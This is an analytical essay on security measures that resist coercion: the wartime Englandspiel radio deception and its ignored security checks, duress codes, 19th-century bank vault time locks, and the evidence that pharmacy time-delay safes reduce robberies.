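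Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941, and the Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, his security check was to misspell every 16th letter, or a multiple such as the 32nd. The Germans knew such checks existed, so he falsely told them his was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop".

On 12 or 15 March, Lauwers sent three messages that he had encoded, with the check included, before his arrest. On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left the check out. Time's *Books*, a review of the memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer who ran the deception, dates the decisive transmission to 15 March and may have merged the two occasions.

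At the time, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, received all the radio messages. It noticed the missing check and told SOE. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his capture, all with the correct check. Even so, Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. SOE postponed the arrival of the next agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies. On the night of 27 March it dropped the agent, Nol Baatsen, and the man waiting to meet him worked for the Germans.

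Lauwers also misread the short postponement as a sign that London had understood his warning and was now deceiving the Germans, so he went on transmitting. By his later account, he also worked the word "caught" into his transmissions, first in pieces and eventually in full, but London didn't react.

Another captured operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his check. SOE told him to teach a fellow operator how to use security checks and reminded him not to forget his own. This exposed the omission to his captors, and he then had little choice but to give Giskes the real check. The Independent quotes one such reply, "You ought to use your security checks," and says it alerted the Germans to the existence of the checks, but by TracesOfWar's account they already knew.

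Sources differ on the number of victims. On 28 January 1953 a member of Parliament said that 54 British agents had fallen into German hands and that the Germans had executed 47 of them at Mauthausen concentration camp. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden replied that the figures were "substantially correct" as far as he knew, but he wouldn't accept that Lauwers was responsible (Hansard, *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*). *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) gives 51 Dutch agents dropped by SOE, while *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence* (Braat, 2018) gives 40. The counts may cover different services or periods.

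### Why the same warning worked for MI6

A missing security check could be enough to make London break off contact. The Germans arrested Willem van der Reyden, an MI6 operator, in February 1942 and made him transmit. According to TracesOfWar, he left out his check and MI6 broke off contact. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on German records of the operation, partly supports this account. It cites a German police official's claim that Van der Reyden called London under German control and got no answer, but it doesn't explain London's silence.

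SOE had some reason to distrust the checks, because weak transmitters garbled messages and a check that depended on one wrong letter was easily lost. But staff often didn't decode the groups that contained the check. When they found one missing, they looked into that case alone and didn't track missing checks over time. They relied mainly on whether the content, which Giskes was writing, sounded right.

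A running record of missing checks would have helped SOE. Suppose, with invented figures, that SOE had put the chance that Lauwers was a prisoner at 5%, and had assumed that a captive always omitted the check and that a free operator's check went missing in one message out of 20. After one missing check, the chance that he was a prisoner would be 51%. After two in a row, it would be 95%. Bad equipment might spoil several messages in succession, which would make the second missing check weaker evidence, but the 17 correct messages made bad equipment an unlikely explanation.

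SOE also had a lot to lose by believing the warning. According to Becker and Becker, it twice came close to being abolished, faced hostility from other parts of the British government and was under extraordinary pressure to perform. If Lauwers was a prisoner, its Dutch section had almost nothing to show. The mistake continued under a new head, S. Bingham, whom Braat lists as serving from August 1942 to November 1943.

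The British also doubted clearer warnings. On 23 June 1943 MI6 received a telegram reporting the arrest of eight SOE parachutists, and the resulting inquiry mainly questioned whether the source was reliable. Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, then escaped and brought the story to Britain. The British put them in Brixton Prison, suspecting that the Germans had sent them. The Germans ended the deception themselves in April 1944 with a mocking radio message. Giskes remembered sending it over four circuits on 1 April, but according to the CIA note, which cites his own memo, he sent it over three circuits between 1 and 4 April.

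Some people have wondered whether London really missed the warnings. Becker and Becker mention a 2003 doctoral thesis by Jo Wolters that portrays the affair as a deliberate British deception. If Wolters is right, someone in London understood the warnings and sacrificed the agents. In Becker and Becker's own account, SOE noticed nothing, despite Lauwers's attempts to warn it.

### Phones that erase themselves

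A machine can act on a duress signal without a person first deciding whether to believe it. A duress PIN that erases a phone needs no dispatcher, and repeated false alarms don't make the software less likely to respond. The owner, rather than a dispatcher, bears the consequences of a mistake, because entering the PIN by accident can destroy everything she hasn't backed up.

The coercer will also see that the phone is empty, which puts the owner in the same danger as the journalist in Specter's border example. The duress code erases the phone whether the owner enters it for a robber or for an official with a warrant. Depending on the country and the circumstances, erasing it during a lawful search could count as destroying evidence.

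*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people about where duress passwords would be useful. Participants named critical systems and institutions, because a successful attack could have serious consequences, and personal accounts such as banking. Critical systems look more promising, since their operators can train a small group of users and keep someone ready to respond. A bank would give the code to millions of customers who would almost never need it. The survey collected opinions, so it can't show whether either group of users would remember the password under threat.

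### What a signal needs at the receiving end

Receivers should decide what to do about a signal before one arrives, because afterwards they may have reasons to explain it away. Let *p* be the chance that a signal is genuine, *L* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. A response is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If there are 200 false signals for every genuine one, *L* has to be more than 200 times *C*. At that ratio, it may be hard to justify sending armed police to every cash-machine signal. Postponing a parachute drop does much less harm than losing an agent, so SOE should have acted on a much weaker suspicion.

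Doubtful signals are easier to take seriously when the first response is less drastic. The receiver can delay the requested action while checking, provided the coercer doesn't control the means of checking. SOE asked Jordaan about his missing security check over a radio link that the Germans controlled. An alarm company runs a similar risk when it phones an office where staff are under threat, although staff can agree beforehand on a harmless-sounding answer that means "send help".

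The decision should also belong to someone with no stake in the outcome. MI6 noticed Lauwers's missing check, but SOE's Dutch section, whose own network was at risk, decided what it meant. An independent receiver with a record of each sender's earlier signals would have been better placed to judge.

Hamilton Police Service says silent duress alarms require regular training for alarm companies and their customers. Unannounced tests could show whether the alarm gets through and how long people take to act on it. Testers need a safe way to call off the response so that a drill doesn't send armed officers to someone's door.

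## Vault time locks that nobody can open early

Unlike a duress signal, a time lock works even if nobody responds in time, because no code or key can open the vault before the hour the bank set when locking up. American banks began buying these locks in the 1870s, after burglars had learned to force combinations out of the people who knew them.

### Why burglars turned to the cashier

Banks fitted more and more combination locks during the 1860s, and burglars found ways around them. CrimeReads describes a device called the "little joker", a disc hidden under the dial that recorded where the dial stopped. Burglars had to enter the bank at least twice to use it. By the early 1870s they preferred to drill into the lock and move the tumblers with a wire, which took great dexterity.

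Threatening someone who knew the combination took much less skill than opening the vault without it. In *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (Circuit Court, D. Connecticut, 1881), a patent case, the judge dated these "masked burglaries" from 1866 and wrote that the alarmed public demanded a remedy.

The gang that robbed the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts had first tried harder methods, digging and explosives. Moffett's *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons* (1897) describes how they hid in a house in Elmira, New York, for six weeks and dug down towards a bank vault every night, until the bank's president noticed white dust on the vault floor. In Pittston, Pennsylvania, two of them crouched inside a vault through twelve explosions, then had to flee just as they reached most of the money.

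Around midnight on 25 January 1876, five masked men tied up the Northampton bank's cashier, John Whittelsey, and six other people at his house. Whittelsey first gave them false combination numbers. Two of the men then beat him for three hours and threatened to shoot him, and towards four in the morning he gave up the keys and the real combination. The gang took money and securities worth an estimated $1.25 million. Much of this belonged to customers who kept valuables in the vault, and some of them lost everything they had. The bank recovered about $700,000 in securities more than two years later.

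Whittelsey had previously known only half the combination, and a clerk had known the rest. According to Moffett, the directors gave Whittelsey the full combination on the advice of a safe company's representative, who was secretly working for the gang.

### How the lock holds the door

James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, built a time lock in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. On 26 May 1874 he fitted it to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, which used it for nearly forty years. These details come from Sargent's own company, whose history the safe dealer Safeguard Safes repeats in *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*.

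The same history calls it the first time lock on a bank vault door, but My Time Machines describes an earlier one, which Amos Holbrook fitted at a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, in 1858. It ran without incident for eight years. Holbrook and his successors made fewer than a dozen time locks, and Sargent's company was the first to produce them on a large scale.

A vault door of this period had several heavy bolts that moved together when someone turned a handle. The combination lock blocked the bolts, and Sargent added a separate time lock that blocked them too. In the version his company sold from 1877, it worked as follows:

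1. With the door open, an employee winds the clocks inside it and sets their dials to the number of hours the vault should stay shut.
2. He raises a piece of metal called the drop bolt into the path of the door's bolts, then closes and locks the door.
3. While the clocks run, anyone who dials the right combination releases the combination lock, but the drop bolt still holds the door.
4. When a dial reaches zero, the drop bolt falls out of the way. The door then opens to anyone who has the combination.

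Sargent's patent, which the Circuit Court quotes at length, describes burglars seizing a bank officer at night, carrying him to the bank and forcing him to open the combination lock. He can't open the time lock for them. Sargent argued that a second combination lock wouldn't give the same protection, because burglars could bring the holders of both combinations to the bank.

He also explained why the two locks had to be independent. A combination lock has a spindle running through the door, and burglars could punch the lock out of position. The time lock needed no hole in the door, so they couldn't reach it that way. But a time lock alone would leave the vault open to anyone at the set hour.

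The clocks also had to run for as long as the bank was closed. If a bank is open from nine in the morning to four in the afternoon, six days a week, its clock must run for 17 hours on an ordinary night, 41 hours from Saturday to Monday, and 65 hours if Monday is a holiday. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, a collector's history of Sargent's company, reports that the first dials were marked to 48 hours but the springs were too weak, so the company told banks to wind them for no more than 46. That was enough for an ordinary Sunday but not for a holiday weekend. A 66-hour version followed in 1878, and 72 hours had become standard by 1886.

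Samuel Little's 1874 patent covered a clock that engaged the time lock at a set hour, which could be later than closing time. Until that hour, robbers could still force the cashier to reopen the vault with the combination. The New Haven Savings Bank avoided this delay by setting its clock for an hour before it closed the vault, so the time lock engaged as soon as an employee threw the bolts.

### The risk of a stopped clock

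If a time lock's only clock stops during the night, the bank can't open its vault in the morning. Sargent's company and its main competitor, Yale, therefore fitted two clock movements, either of which could release the bolts.

Suppose each movement has a chance *q* of stopping before it releases the lock, and the two fail independently. The chance that both stop is *q*². If *q* is one in a thousand and the bank locks up 300 times a year, it can expect a lockout about every three years with one movement and about every 3,300 years with two. These figures are invented, and real movements may fail together, since both might need oil or burglars might damage both with an explosion.

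The second movement makes an early opening more likely. If each movement has a small chance *e* of releasing the lock too soon, two movements raise that chance to about 2*e*. The combination lock still keeps the door shut after an early release, but a kidnapped cashier can open the combination lock. Makers who fitted two movements accepted a little more of this risk to make lockouts much rarer.

Before the vault closes, a robber could also threaten or bribe the person who sets the clocks into setting an early opening. Emory Stockwell's 1876 patent partly addressed this with a locked cover over the controls that set the hours. An employee could wind the clocks through holes in the cover but needed another key to change the hours. The court thought the idea too obvious to count as an invention, but the cover divided the job between two people if the bank gave that key to someone else.

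The Hall company sold cheaper locks with a single movement and elaborate overrides in case it stopped. A second movement reduces the risk of a lockout without giving robbers an override they can force staff to use.

A lockout could be expensive. After the Northampton robbers broke the dials off the vault door, the bank had to send to New York for an expert and couldn't get in until late that night. By the late 1880s, according to My Time Machines, Yale's customers paid about $10 a year for an inspection and $5 for insurance against lockouts. The same history claims that nobody has documented a lockout with a properly maintained mechanical lock that had at least two movements, but this is a collector's claim that no survey of banks supports. The electronic time locks of the 1970s were less reliable, and flat batteries shut some owners out.

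### Robbers who learned of the lock too late

Burglars in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, forced someone to open a bank's combination lock, then heard the time lock ticking and gave up. The Circuit Court cited this as proof that Sargent's arrangement worked. The time lock protected the money, but the burglars had threatened or hurt someone before they heard it.

In the Northfield raid of September 1876, Joseph Heywood saved the bank's money by lying about the time lock, but the robbers killed him. The raid began at about two in the afternoon, when a bank's time lock would normally have been off for hours, so a robber who understood these locks had good reason to doubt him.

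One of the robbers called Heywood a liar. They struck him on the head with a revolver, cut his neck and fired a shot beside his head to make him open the safe. His two colleagues also said they couldn't unlock it, which was true because it was already unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood enough not to try the door, but they kept hurting him in case he was lying.

They had little time to think it over. The raid lasted seven minutes, according to the Athol Daily News article *Joseph Lee Heywood*, and townspeople were shooting at the men outside.

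Other bankers held up his refusal as an example. The OCC records that Minnesota bankers praised it in a Boston newspaper and that more than 450 banks gave over $12,000 to a fund in his name. This praise may have encouraged other cashiers to resist.

### The janitor of the Manhattan Savings Institution

Early on Sunday 27 October 1878, masked men entered the apartment of Louis Werckle, the janitor of the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York, who lived above the bank. They handcuffed him and his wife and, by his account in *A Great American Bank Robbery* (1879), threatened them with instant death. Werckle gave up the keys and the vault combination. According to CrimeReads, the robbers also said they would come back and kill him if the numbers were wrong.

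The combination opened the outer vault. The robbers then spent about three hours using wedges, hammers and chisels to break into the safe inside. They left with about $2.75 million in bonds and cash.

None of these accounts mentions a time lock. The robbers opened the vault with the combination on a Sunday morning, so no time lock can have been engaged on that door. The inner safe might have had one, since they broke into it by force. A time lock on the vault, set to open at ten o'clock on Monday, would have made Werckle's combination useless for another 28 hours. The robbers had good tools and might have attacked the vault door instead, but that would have taken longer and made more noise.

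According to newspaper reports gathered in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*, janitors of bank buildings in the city generally had the combination. Without a time lock on the vault, the bank's security at night depended on its janitor, a fifty-year-old man who lived upstairs with his sick wife and her mother. Some of the reports cast suspicion on him afterwards.

The bank lost much less than the robbers took. More than $2.5 million of the haul was in registered bonds, which are hard for a thief to sell because the issuer records who owns them. Congress and the New York legislature authorized replacements, and the bank put its loss at $241,000, not counting the cost of suspending withdrawals. A lawyer had offered to return the stolen bonds for a ransom, and the replacements gave the bank a reason to refuse. In the payoff model, replaceable bonds reduce *V*, the value of the prize,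 without making anyone harder to coerce. This reduction didn't protect Werckle, because the robbers came anyway.

### How quickly banks bought time locks

Banks were wary of time locks at first, because they shut out the owner as well as the robber. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, kidnappings of bank managers in the late 1860s changed the banks' minds, and customers soon expected banks to have a time lock. The Circuit Court wrote in 1881 that banks used Sargent's combination of locks "very extensively". The small town of Northfield had a time lock little more than two years after Morrison did.

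The sales figures are less certain. According to *Invention & Technology*, Sargent's main early lock, the Model 2, sold thousands. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* gives a guess of many hundreds, perhaps a thousand, made by 1927. One surviving Model 2 from about 1886 has the case number 1087, so production had probably passed a thousand by then if the company numbered the cases in order. But Sargent also sold other models, and other makers sold their own. None of these sources gives the share of banks that had a time lock in any year.

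Price may have slowed adoption. A Model 2 cost about $400 in 1874, sometimes as much as the safe it protected. In 1877, Sargent's company and Yale agreed to divide the market and fix prices, and they used their patents to keep competitors out.

### Whether coercion at night became rarer

The claim that time locks ended masked burglaries comes from trade histories, which give no measurements to support it. Testing it would require counting forced openings at night before and after banks installed the locks, or comparing banks with and without them.

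The court's account also came out of a lawsuit in which the companies that owned Sargent's patent had to convince the judge that his design met a real need, so they had good reason to stress the danger and the lock's success. Two years later, in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Berkshire Nat. Bank and Another* (1883), another federal judge, Lowell, held the same patent claim void. That ruling is a reason not to rely on the first judge's enthusiasm, though it doesn't disprove the story about the burglaries.

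The Northampton robbery came 20 months after the installation at Morrison, and the Manhattan robbery came more than four years after it. Neither vault had a time lock holding it shut, so they show what could happen without one. At Great Barrington a working lock stopped the theft, but one success doesn't show how often time locks deterred robbers. The mechanism is a better reason for confidence than the history, because a working time lock prevents robbers from forcing someone to open the vault with the combination at three in the morning, whether or not it reduces the number of attempts.

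### What robbers could do instead

Robbers could still break in by force, without anyone's combination. An 1893 report to the US Treasury described experts breaking into many popular safes. They could use nitroglycerine at the edge of a door without drilling a hole, and one hand-operated drill cut a four-inch opening in less than two hours. Only sophisticated burglars had such tools.

Kidnappers could also wait for the lock to open. At Northampton the last of the gang stayed in Whittelsey's house until six in the morning, about six hours after they arrived. If a time lock had released the vault at nine, the gang would have had to guard seven people for three more hours and then rob the bank in daylight, with other staff arriving. That would have been much riskier for the gang and more frightening for their captives. A time lock protects against this kind of kidnapping only if the vault opens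 when other people are around to notice something wrong.

The easiest alternative was to rob the bank while it was open. By the 1930s, hold-up men had largely replaced safe-breakers in the United States, and press reports put the number of armed bank hold-ups at about 2,200 in ten years. Time locks may have contributed to this shift, but stronger safes also discouraged burglars, and cars made it easier to escape after a daytime raid. Northfield doesn't prove that time locks pushed robbery into opening hours, because people had blamed the James gang for a bank robbery in Liberty, Missouri, eight years before Sargent's lock reached Morrison.

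Sargent designed his lock so that staff could open the vault with the combination alone during the day. To protect cash during working hours, banks needed a lock that started a delay when someone tried to open it.

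## Time-delay safes and the evidence from pharmacies

A time-delay lock lets staff open a safe at any time of day, but only after a fixed wait. Walgreens, a US pharmacy chain, told the trade magazine Drug Topics that banks and retailers already used such locks widely. The chain fitted its first time-delay safes in Washington State in 2009 to protect the drugs robbers most often wanted. Several Canadian provinces later required every pharmacy to have one, so robbery counts from those provinces provide rare evidence on whether a short wait deters robbers.

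### Code, wait and opening

In Ontario, the profession's regulator sets the rule, which Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes* explains. Pharmacies must keep all narcotics in a solid metal safe that a robber can't easily carry away. Opening it takes three steps:

1. The pharmacist enters the code.
2. An electronic timer keeps the safe locked for at least five minutes.
3. She takes out what she needs and locks the safe again, so the next opening requires another wait.

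The College bans override codes, keys and every other way around the delay, since a robber could force a pharmacist to use them.

Unlike a cashier facing a time lock, a pharmacist with a time-delay safe can enter the code when a robber demands it. She doesn't have to refuse or lie, but only to convince him that the wait is real.

The signs help with that. Ontario pharmacies must post them at every public entrance and near the dispensary counter. The US chain CVS also puts them on safes and drive-through windows, according to CBS News' *CVS Installs Time-Delay Safes At All Illinois Pharmacy Locations*. Signs can also stop a robber before he makes a threat, as Schelling's argument requires. Calgary police told Global News that several would-be robbers had come in, seen the signs and walked out.

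### How a wait changes the chance of capture

The average pharmacy robbery takes less than two minutes and some take under 35 seconds, according to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Time-delay safes across BC to reduce pharmacy robberies* (2015). A five-minute delay extends a two-minute robbery to seven minutes. US police reached 26.4% of reported robberies within five minutes and another 38.9% in six to ten, according to the Justice Department's 2006 figures.

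Suppose police arrivals are spread evenly within each of those periods and someone raises a silent alarm as the robber walks in. Police then have about an 11% chance of arriving within two minutes (2/5 × 26.4%) and about a 42% chance of arriving within seven (26.4% + 2/5 × 38.9%). The table shows how these chances change with a longer delay or a later alarm.

| When staff raise the alarm | No delay (robber stays 2 minutes) | Five-minute delay (7 minutes) | Ten-minute delay (12 minutes) |
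|---|---|---|---|
| As he enters | 11% | 42% | At least 65% |
| One minute later | 5% | 34% | At least 65% |
| After he leaves | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Police need time to travel, so it's likely that 11% is too high and the real improvement is larger. The delay doesn't help in the last row, because nobody has called the police. A time-delay safe works best with a silent alarm that staff can use without the robber noticing.

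Vancouver's police chief said in 2015 that some criminals had taken $10,000 worth of drugs in 90 seconds, according to CTV News. Suppose a robber keeps $10,000 of drugs only if he gets away, and treats capture as a $50,000 loss, an invented figure. Without a delay, he has an 11% chance of capture and expects to gain 0.89 × $10,000 − 0.11 × $50,000 = $3,400. With a five-minute delay, he expects to lose $15,200. If he gives up and leaves after two minutes, he still runs the original 11% risk of capture but gets no drugs.

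WISH-TV's *Teen arrested for attempted robbery at CVS* reports that a 17-year-old in Lawrence, Indiana, handed a pharmacist a threatening note, grew impatient while waiting for the safe and fled. By then the pharmacist had slipped away to call the police, and officers had surrounded the store. This was an unusually easy case because their station was less than a block away.

Pharmacists elsewhere may have less faith in the police. *Police response 'insufficient' for crimes against pharmacies, report owners* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey by Britain's National Pharmacy Association, in which 93% of pharmacies that had reported a crime in the past year said the response was insufficient. The survey covered all types of crime and didn't measure response times, but a delay will deter robbers less if they learn that the police don't come.

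### The British Columbia evaluation

On 15 September 2015, British Columbia became the first Canadian province to require time-delay safes in all community pharmacies. Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, tested the effect with monthly police counts of robberies in four regions up to April 2017. The counts began in 2001 for Vancouver and in 2006 for Vancouver Island, the Interior and the rest of the Lower Mainland.

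The researchers used negative binomial regression, which suits rare events whose monthly counts vary more than a simple random process would produce. They added a structural break, meaning that the model allowed both the level and the trend of robberies to change when the rule took effect. In simplified form:

ln(expected robberies in a month) = *a* + *bD* + *gT* + other terms

*D* is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards. *T* is 0 before the rule and then rises by 1 each month. The other terms allow for the long-term trend, the season and the number of days in the month. An immediate effect multiplies the expected count by *e*ᵇ, and a change in trend multiplies it by a further *e*ᵍ each month.

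For Vancouver, the full model gave an *e*ᵇ of 0.167, an 83% fall. After the researchers removed the variables that weren't statistically significant, the final model gave a 94% fall.

| Region | Full model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Immediate fall of 83% | Immediate fall of 94% |
| Rest of Lower Mainland | No significant effect | Fall of about 20% a month |
| Interior | Fall of about 20% a month | Fall of about 19% a month |
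| Vancouver Island | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The result for the rest of the Lower Mainland depends heavily on which variables stay in the model. The full model estimates a monthly fall of 12%, but its standard error gives a 95% range from a 29% fall to a 9% rise. In the final model, which uses the same data, the range is a fall of 6% to 33%. Removing variables because they look unimportant tends to make the remaining estimates seem more certain than they are, so 83% is the safer figure for Vancouver. The Interior's final result is also weak, because it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Vancouver Island had so few robberies that the researchers thought the method could easily have missed a real effect.

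### Other explanations for Vancouver's fall

The rules that required the safes also required security cameras, motion sensors and signs, and some pharmacies had to install monitored alarms and physical barriers too. The study measures the effect of the whole package, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the delay.

Andresen and colleagues note that existing pharmacies had three years to comply with the bylaws, so many may not have had a working safe on the first day. An immediate fall could therefore be due more to the publicity and the signs than to the safes.

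Vancouver's robberies also seem to start falling in 2014, a year before the rule. The researchers attribute this to unusually high counts in April and July 2013, without which the peak largely disappears. Counts in the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016) partly support this explanation. Pharmacies reported 39 robberies in 2014 (3.3 a month), 41 between January and 14 September 2015 (4.8 a month), and 8 in the ten months after that (0.8 a month). But these figures cover the whole province, so robberies in Vancouver could still have peaked earlier.

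With counts this small, minor decisions matter. The College cut its 2016 count from seven to five by reclassifying two robberies as thefts.

No similar region went without the rule, so the study had no true control group. The researchers instead looked at robberies of all kinds, which had been falling in Vancouver for years while pharmacy robberies rose. A general decline in robbery is therefore an unlikely explanation for the later fall in pharmacy robberies, but drug robbers might have changed their habits for other reasons. Illicit fentanyl was becoming easier to buy at about this time, although the researchers say the crisis spiked roughly a year after the rule. Some of the fall might also have happened anyway, because regulators usually act after a bad period. Vancouver's pharmacy robberies had risen 160% between 2012 and 2013, according to the College's summary, *An evaluation of bylaw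 and policy changes on pharmacy robberies in British Columbia*.

The study wasn't fully independent either. One of its authors, B. Nakagawa, appears to be Bob Nakagawa, the registrar who helped launch the safes for the College in 2015.

Alberta College of Pharmacy's *An effective deterrent* (2022) presents the study's 94% figure, without its qualifications, as the fall in pharmacy robberies across British Columbia. A simple province-wide comparison happens to give the same percentage. Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* reports 36 robberies in 2013/14 and two in 2016/17. That comparison uses only two separate years and doesn't account for trends, while the study's figure is a model's estimate of an immediate change in Vancouver. The provincial total also includes Vancouver's robberies, so the two figures don't independently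 confirm each other.

### Results in Alberta and Ontario

Alberta required the safes in all pharmacies from 1 July 2022, and Ontario approved its own rule in March 2023. Police and regulators have published these counts for the largest cities:

| City | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | 25 | 89 | 58 | 3 by 26 September | – |
| Edmonton | 21 | 39 | 10 | 6 between 29 March and 3 May | – |
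| Toronto | – | 49 | 123 | 60 by about 10 April | 10 by about 10 April |

Calgary provides the best evidence on timing. According to Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023), 14 of the city's 58 pharmacy robberies in 2022 came after the deadline. The other 44 came in the first half of the year, about the same pace as in 2021, so robberies fell by 68% in the second half. Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time-delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) makes the fall look larger by comparing the 14 robberies, which cover only about six months, with all 89 in 2021. The 2022 total is uncertain, because Global News' *Rising number of pharmacy robberies has pharmacists concerned for safety* (2022) cites a police count of more than 60 by September.

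Robberies in Edmonton stopped after April 2022, so the decline began before the deadline. Some pharmacies had probably installed safes early, but nobody has published the dates. But after a year without a reported armed robbery, the city had six in about five weeks (Alberta College of Pharmacy, *Pharmacy teams must remain vigilant to prevent robberies*, 2023).

Toronto police announced an 82% fall in pharmacy robberies in early 2024. CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto* (2024) reports 10 robberies by 10 April, compared with 60 by the same point in 2023, which is a fall of 83%. But early 2023 was exceptionally bad. At the 2021 rate, Toronto would have had about 13 robberies by 10 April, so the 2024 figure was only modestly below the level before the surge.

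Peel, the region west of Toronto, has published newer results, though only as percentages. According to Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025), pharmacy robberies rose 234% in 2021 and another 400% in 2022, then fell 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. Those percentages imply that for every 100 robberies in 2020, there were 1,670 in 2022 and about 171 in 2024, so most of the surge had been reversed but robberies were still above their 2020 level. Police also reported that 75% of attempts in 2025 through early November had failed, but didn't say how many attempts there were.

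### CVS, Walgreens and the Indianapolis arrests

CVS installed the safes in 158 stores in the Indianapolis area in 2015 and reported 70% fewer pharmacy robberies there within a year. By 2023 it had installed them in more than 9,000 stores and reported a 50% drop in robberies overall, according to Newsday's *CVS installs time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores* (2023). Indianapolis was having a severe wave of robberies when CVS chose it for the first safes, which may explain some of the difference between the two figures.

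Walgreens claims a 76% reduction across 1,400 stores. In Washington State, its robberies fell from 24 to 3 within six months of the safes' introduction. The company told the Arizona Daily Star that thefts fell 84% at stores in several states. These are company figures, with no published comparison to similar stores without safes.

In Indianapolis, other things changed while CVS was installing its safes. Police joined federal agencies in an operation that led to the indictment of 35 people over 62 robberies, and some stores hired armed guards. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, juveniles recruited by adult dealers committed 85% of the city's pharmacy robberies in 2015, so arresting a few dealers might have prevented many crimes. In Indiana Public Media's *Indiana On Track For Dramatic Drop In Pharmacy Robberies* (2017), a spokesman for the US attorney's office attributed that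 year's fall to changes in how the office handled the cases. CVS Health is more cautious about the safes than many who quote it. Its *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019) says they work "in combination with other measures".

### What robbers did instead

Time-delay safes at one chain can make its competitors more attractive to robbers. Walgreens fitted them in its Indiana stores a year before CVS did, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies*. In 2015, 87% of losses were at a single retailer, which Pharmacy Times' *Recent Pharmacy Robbery Statistics* doesn't name. If it was CVS, robbers may have been avoiding Walgreens because it already had safes. That would be evidence that the safes protected the stores that had them, but also that the robbers went elsewhere.

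After CVS installed its own time-delay safes, some robbers travelled from Indianapolis to small towns. In January 2017, two of them threatened pharmacy staff with a handgun in Elwood, about 40 miles away, and herded the staff into a bathroom. Campus Safety's *Indiana Pharmacy Robberies Increase Amid Stronger Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions* also reports a shift to smaller suburban pharmacies that might not have the safes.

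These moves can't have replaced most of the lost robberies within Indiana, because the state's total fell from 170 in 2015 to 78 in 2016 and 24 in 2017, according to the DEA's *Federal Armed Robbery Reports of Controlled Substances*. The national total still rose, from 852 in 2015 to 877 in 2017. Some robbers may have crossed into neighbouring states, as the press reported at the time, but much of the national total came from California, which is too far away for robbers from Indiana to be the explanation.

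Robberies can shift to stores without time-delay safes, which is one reason to require the safes everywhere. James Morrison, who chaired the Ontario College's board, says police warned from the beginning that the policy would work only if every pharmacy took part.

Robbers can also take what isn't in the safe. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect unable to force open Phoenix Walgreens safe* describes an armed man who couldn't get into the safe and left with two cash drawers. In January 2026, three suspects attacked a driver delivering weight-loss drugs to a pharmacy near Philadelphia and took about $16,000 worth, according to CBS News. Nothing links that robbery to the safes, but a safe can't protect drugs during delivery.

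Time-delay safes don't protect against forged prescriptions, because a pharmacist who believes one is genuine opens the safe willingly. CTV News reports 132 attempted forgeries in Alberta by 26 June 2026, compared with 149 in all of 2025. The safes probably didn't cause this increase, because Alberta had required them for four years by then and forgeries had fallen between 2024 and 2025.

A persistent coercer could defeat the delay by threatening the pharmacist in advance. If he phones and tells her to have the drugs ready at ten o'clock, she can enter the code at five to ten, and he doesn't have to spend any longer in the store than he would without a safe.

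### The danger to staff during the wait

Jakleen Abdelmalak's pharmacy in Mississauga, Ontario, was robbed twice within three days in April 2022. By April 2024 she had used a time-delay safe for just over a year. In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone* (2024), she says the safes should deter crime overall but could put staff at more risk when an anxious robber suspects someone has called the police. She knew other pharmacists who had been robbed despite having the safes.

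An Edmonton detective said delays don't escalate violence and that most robbers give up and leave. Walgreens said it had received no reports of robbers becoming aggressive over the locked cabinets, and Morrison wrote that there was "no evidence" of increased risk. CVS didn't answer directly when CBS News asked about violence during the wait. None of them gave injury counts from before and after the safes were introduced, so the lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring.

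Staff as a group can be safer even if each remaining robbery becomes more dangerous. If robberies fall by 83%, the average harm in each one would have to rise about sixfold to cancel the benefit. With Calgary's 68% fall, it would have to roughly triple. Increases that large seem unlikely, since robbers in British Columbia already used weapons in 92% of cases. But a lower overall risk doesn't protect a pharmacist who is alone with an armed man for five minutes, and she needs to know beforehand that she should obey him and start the timer.

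### Safes left open for convenience

According to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023), Calgary had three pharmacy robberies in the first nine months of 2023, and the safe was open in all three. The locks gave no protection in those robberies, but three cases aren't many. If half of all pharmacies left their safes open, all three robbers would find one open by chance one time in eight. If only a fifth did, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

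The Edmonton detective had visited several pharmacies where the safe door was hanging open, and said an open safe was just "a cupboard". Staff have an obvious reason to leave it open, because they and their patients have to wait each time a locked safe is opened. The pharmacy chains consulted in Alberta called the effect on their work manageable, but they had chosen to install the safes, so their view may not hold for a small pharmacy with one pharmacist on duty.

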